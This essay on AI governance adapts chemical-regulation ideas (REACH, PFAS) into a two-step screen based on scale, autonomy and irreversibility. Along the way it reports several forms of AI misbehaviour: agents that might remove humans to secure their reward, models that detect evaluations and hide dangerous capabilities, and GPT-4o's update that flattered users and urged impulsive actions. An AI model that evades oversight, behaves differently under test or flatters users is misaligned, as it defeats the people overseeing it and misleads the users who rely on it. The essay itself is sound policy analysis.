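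Dodds called the proposal a thought experiment and listed problems with it. For example, governments might prefer to ban some uses outright, and few uses may need data similar enough for sharing to help. The proposed duties would depend on what a system is for. Dodds did not carry over REACH's tonnage bands, the part of the regulation that depends on scale.

Miranda Bogen compares AI with PFAS in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026). Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. Bogen expects some harms from AI to build up in the same way, through many small exposures. For example, a hiring system might consistently rank certain candidates a little lower.

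Such a harm is hard to see. Suppose the system cuts one group's chance of an interview from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. Someone who sends 50 applications can expect 4.5 interviews instead of 5, and would be unlikely to notice. Across a million applications, the group loses 10,000 interviews. An auditor would need about 13,500 applications from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence.

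Bogen mainly proposes separating risk assessment, which estimates a harm, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. The US National Academy of Sciences made this distinction in 1983, after federal agencies had produced very different estimates from the same studies. Without it, assessors may adjust their findings to suit a policy, and officials may present a political choice as a scientific one. Bogen also acknowledges that the analogy between chemicals and AI has limits. The number of chemicals is fairly limited, while new AI models keep appearing and small changes can make them more or less safe. Restricting a system that produces text and images also affects free expression.

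Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* (2026) uses plastics to argue that a technology is hard to remove once people depend on it. Researchers found plastic in seabirds' stomachs in the 1960s, but this did not make it obvious that tiny particles would turn up in human brains six decades later. The essay recommends rules graded by risk, as in the EU's AI Act, along with public education and exercises to anticipate harms in each sector, but these remedies rely on foreseeing harms, which people failed to do with plastics.

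None of the three writers proposes selecting AI systems by their autonomy, scale or irreversibility. The idea of screening AI systems for these amplifiers is an inference from their comparisons.

### Proposals that start from autonomy

Some AI researchers already describe autonomy as an amplifier. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2024 that increases in capabilities and autonomy may "massively amplify AI's impact". METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, recommends formal standards for measuring capabilities that threaten the public directly, such as the ability to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also recommends standards for capabilities that would "amplify risks from AI systems", including long-horizon autonomy, automated AI research and the ability to subvert human control.

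*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments control the resources needed to build long-term planning agents and forbid developers to build them. These agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over a long period and could plan far more effectively than people. An advanced agent whose objective is to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if they might withhold that reward. Cohen and colleagues think testing is unlikely to uncover this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent.

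Under this proposal, a regulator would not have to show that a particular agent is dangerous. But the proposal starts from a named hazard, the loss of human control, so it is not hazard-agnostic. It more closely resembles the EU's proposed PFAS restriction, which covers a whole class because its members share a property. However, "sufficiently capable" still needs a definition, whereas chemists can identify a PFAS from its structure. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), the only specific criterion that Cohen and colleagues suggest is the computing power used in training.

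Osogami shares Ball and Ramakrishnan's doubts about that criterion and would instead regulate agents by how long they operate autonomously. In the simplest version, a regulator who knows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk may allow T actions in a row. This limit is easier to apply than the impact measures that researchers tested in small simulations, because anyone with access to an agent's records can count its actions, whereas those measures need a description of the agent's whole surroundings.

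A weakness of the rule is that a regulator could extend the limit indefinitely, because each extra action looks safe, while the total risk grew. If every action added a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a sequence of 1,000 actions would carry a risk of 0.1 per cent, and a million actions a risk of 63 per cent. Counting actions also gives correcting a spelling mistake the same weight as transferring money.

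### The chemical argument restated for AI

The argument for acting on persistence before anyone knows of a harm can be adapted to AI as follows:

1. Evaluators cannot list every way an AI system might do harm.
2. They can observe its autonomy, scale and irreversibility before or during release.
3. Wider use with less supervision makes it more likely that some unlisted harm will occur.
4. A late discovery costs more if nobody can withdraw the system or undo its effects.
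5. Therefore, a strong enough amplifier is sufficient reason to act.

#### Do tests cover only the harms on a list?

The first premise has good support. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks in predetermined ways, and 33 tested for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipated. Five tested for problems that other fields had documented but safety researchers had largely ignored, and only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

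Companies' own plans can have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0 per cent for identifying unknown risks, because the framework included no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before deployment.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a developer who concludes from tests that a model is safe assumes the testers considered every route to harm. Testers may be able to do this for misuse, since they only have to think of the routes that malicious people could find. It is much harder for an autonomous system, which might notice routes that no person would. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare tests in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour with the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

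Evaluations can miss even risks on the list. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed before release.

A harm can fall outside the tests, for example when a model is tested only in English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, 75 harmful requests from an English benchmark, in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it answered 35 of the 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog unsafely. Software translated the requests and judged the answers, so some of the 35 may be mistakes, although chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

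The other case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company had discussed the risk of such behaviour, but none of its deployment tests tracked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results looked good.

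Neither case is a true counterpart of CFCs, whose effect on ozone nobody had imagined. Gaikwad's requests came from a list of known harms, and OpenAI knew about flattery. The cases show that tests are incomplete, but not that AI has serious effects nobody can foresee.

#### Can evaluators see the amplifiers early?

The second premise holds best for the irreversibility of published weights. Scale is also partly predictable. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the flattering update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The developer of a new product can only forecast how many people will use it.

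Autonomy is harder to assess because customers can change it. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) notes that most safety evaluations examine requests and answers without the users and products around them. An evaluator measuring autonomy would also have to collect information from real deployments.

#### Does more exposure make harm more likely?

A model's failure rate in tests says little about how many failures people will encounter. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of requests about self-harm and 15.2 per cent of requests for sexual content. These made up 0.05 and 5.93 per cent of real requests, so the formula gives

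self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 1 in 100,000 requests

sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 900 in 100,000 requests

The failure rates differ by a factor of 7, and the estimated exposures by a factor of about 800. The paper gives a lower figure for sexual content, but that figure does not match its own formula. The calculation also does not account for severity, and one answer that encourages suicide may do more damage than hundreds of sexual ones.

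Scale can also help people discover a fault. OpenAI recognised the problem with its update after monitoring early use and feedback for two days. The third premise is therefore most worrying for harms that users do not notice, such as the slightly unfair hiring system.

#### Does a late discovery cost more?

OpenAI could limit the damage quickly. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A company that had published the same model's weights could not have done this. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that precautions before release matter more for open-weight models.

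#### What kind of action follows?

The conclusion depends on what "act" means. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass process rules, since duties to test and report produce the missing evidence. Their main opponents, Bommasani and colleagues, want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy".

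The two positions are compatible if amplifiers trigger only tests, monitoring and gradual release, while bans require evidence of a particular hazard. Cohen and colleagues would reject this division for the agents they fear most, because waiting for test results does not help if the tests cannot reveal the danger.

### Objections and replies

#### Benefits also grow with scale and autonomy

A medical assistant that helps a million people will probably do ten times as much good if it reaches ten million. An agent that needs approval for every step saves little work. A screen based on scale and autonomy could therefore burden the most useful systems.

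Scale is a good reason to test more, but not by itself a reason to wait longer. Suppose a test costs €1 million and has a 5 per cent chance of finding a fault that would cost each user €0.50. With a million users, the expected saving is €25,000, so the test is not worth its price. With 100 million users, the expected saving is €2.5 million, so it is. By contrast, a week's delay with 100 times as many users loses 100 times as much benefit but also prevents 100 times as much harm, so the balance stays the same.

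Irreversibility does change the balance, because a lasting harm continues after everyone has noticed it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, similarly favours policies on AI that automates AI research that focus on serious and irreversible harms and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.

#### Nearly every frontier system would qualify

The most advanced systems usually have many users and can act with little supervision. If a screen flags 19 out of 20 of them, it hardly helps a regulator decide which to examine first.

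Grading each property would preserve more information than a single yes or no. Regulators could also screen deployments rather than models, so that the same model would face fewer duties when it drafts letters than when it sends them without human review. Some duties may still apply to every frontier system. That can be reasonable if compliance costs little, but those duties would be general industry rules and would not help regulators distinguish between systems.

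#### Developers can patch or withdraw a model

The largest difference between a hosted AI system and a spilled chemical is that the hosted system is easy to change, as OpenAI's rapid reversal shows. But that ease of change also caused the problem. OpenAI had combined several changes to the model that each looked beneficial, and it now warns that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

A patch also requires somebody to report the fault. Gaikwad points out that databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so faults that affect people outside that coverage may remain for longer. And restoring an old version does not undo a decision a user made on bad advice. The objection is a strong reason to treat hosted models more leniently than published weights, but not to ignore scale and autonomy in hosted models.

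#### Each deployment is different

Every patient who takes a drug receives the same molecule, so regulators can combine results from thousands of people. Carpenter and Ezell explain that this is much harder with AI, because companies retrain models and add software that changes what the models can do. A test result for one version may not apply to the next.

A regulator could place each duty on whoever controls the property. The developer would test the model at the highest level of autonomy the product allows, and a customer who gave it access to a bank account would have to repeat part of the screen. REACH works similarly when a firm's output grows into a higher tonnage band. But the customer may lack the expertise and the information about the model needed for such tests.

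#### Developers could design around the limits

Suppose extra duties begin when an agent takes more than 100 actions without approval. A developer could avoid them by making the agent ask for permission after every 100th action. In a task of 10,000 actions, the user would then click "approve" 100 times, perhaps without reading anything. The developer could also divide the task among 100 agents that each take 100 actions.

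Regulators can add up the actions of connected agents and check whether users ever refuse a request, but these measures complicate the rule. Some avoidance is welcome, because a developer who escapes a duty by making payments reversible has also reduced the danger. The best limits are therefore those that a company can avoid only by making its system safer.

#### No past cases exist from which to set the limits

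The negotiators who wrote the Stockholm criteria could check them against twelve known pollutants, but AI evaluators have no comparable list of disasters. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor on estimates of extreme AI risk: "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators have no track record of forecasting what future models will be able to do.

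A short record without accidents is not very reassuring either. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent per flight.

Any limits would therefore have to be provisional. This is tolerable if crossing a limit only leads to more testing, since a wrong limit then wastes some money and effort, and the test results help to improve it. A provisional limit would be a poor basis for a ban. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against basing rules on the worst scenario anyone can imagine, because a scenario that ends in the destruction of the world would seem to justify any restriction.

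### A two-step screen applied to three systems

A screen could meet several of these objections by using amplifiers and hazards for different decisions. Amplifiers would first determine how much testing, monitoring and gradual release a system needs. Evidence of a named hazard would then determine whether to prohibit the system. The limits and figures in this example are hypothetical.

| Amplifier | Limit | Duty above the limit |
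|---|---|---|
| Scale | 10 million weekly users | Test 3 million exchanges, release to 1 per cent of users first, and monitor the results |
| Autonomy | 100 actions in a row without a person's approval | Run full-length trials on an isolated computer, keep a log of every action, and provide a way to stop the system |
| Irreversibility | The developer cannot withdraw the system, or people cannot undo more than 1 per cent of its actions | Hire outside testers, and add a delay or trial period before the irreversible step |

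Each limit triggers its own duty so that, unlike in the chemical industry's scoring tool, a low result for one property cannot cancel a high result for another. The duties also apply when a company uses a system internally. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that advanced AI could do serious damage during development, before any test for release.

The second step covers every system, whether or not it exceeds a limit in the first. Evaluators test for named hazards, such as substantial help with biological weapons. If a system fails, the regulator prohibits it until the developer fixes it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a similar approach for open-weight models, with several levels of release and no release for a model that can't be released safely.

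Suppose that three systems all pass the tests for named hazards:

| System | Result under a hazard-only test | Amplifiers over the limit | Result under the two-step screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot with 200 million weekly users | Release to everyone | Scale | One week with 2 million users first |
| Agent that pays invoices for 20,000 small businesses | Release with full payment access | Autonomy and irreversibility | Payments to new recipients wait 24 hours |
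| General-purpose model with published weights | Publish at once | Irreversibility | Three months as a hosted service before publication |

#### The chatbot

Suppose each user has ten exchanges a week and the chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million exchanges. A full release would produce 2,000 cases in the first week, while the trial with 1 per cent of users would produce 20. If the company recognises the fault from those 20 cases, it prevents nearly all the harm.

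A company that releases an AI model gradually might still not recognise a harm if it measures only whether users are satisfied, because people may enjoy advice that is bad for them. OpenAI tried its flattering update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it.

#### The payment agent

The agent makes ten payments a day for each business, or 200,000 in total, and nobody approves them individually. Suppose it makes a mistake in 0.05 per cent of cases and banks can recover half of the mistaken payments:

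- mistaken payments: 200,000 × 0.0005 = 100 a day
- payments nobody can recover: 100 × 0.5 = 50 a day
- loss at an average of €800 each: 50 × 800 = €40,000 a day

A test for weapons, cyberattacks and other catastrophic hazards would not detect this problem. Suppose the 24-hour delay lets the businesses catch 80 of the 100 mistakes before the money leaves. Banks recover half of the other 20, so the lasting loss falls to €8,000 a day. But some honest suppliers get their money a day late.

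This is where the screen works best, because the duty weakens the amplifier itself by making a payment reversible for a day.

#### The open-weight model

Before publication, the evaluators retrain the model to remove its safeguards and repeat the tests for named hazards, since users could also remove the safeguards. The hosted trial is meant to reveal problems that are not on the list. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious unlisted fault and the trial would reveal half of such faults, the trial reduces the chance that the company permanently releases a faulty model from 10 to 5 per cent.

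Users of a hosted service cannot retrain the model freely, so the trial provides little evidence of what they will do with their own copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety, describes measures such as staged deployment as an initial filter against the most foreseeable harms.

Delay also achieves less if similar models are already public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other leading open-weight models performed similarly, so holding back one of them would have kept little from a determined user.

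#### Where the screen goes wrong

The irreversibility limit would also apply to a small translation model with published weights. Researchers would then wait three months for almost no gain in safety. A regulator could exempt models that perform poorly on general tests of ability, but the screen would then depend on capability as well as amplifiers.

Amplifier screening can also miss a dangerous tool, just as a persistence rule misses a short-lived poison, and this is the more serious error. A program that designs proteins for 30 scientists, who review every result before using it, would exceed none of the three limits, yet it could help one of them design a toxin. Only the second step can catch such a program, and only if somebody has thought to test for that hazard.

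The hiring system that Bogen describes could also escape a generic screen. It might rank 5 million applications a year, well below the limit for scale, with a manager approving every decision and able to reverse it. Each safeguard would appear to work while the same group kept losing interviews. An auditor would have to test specifically for discrimination, with thousands of applications from each group, to detect the pattern.
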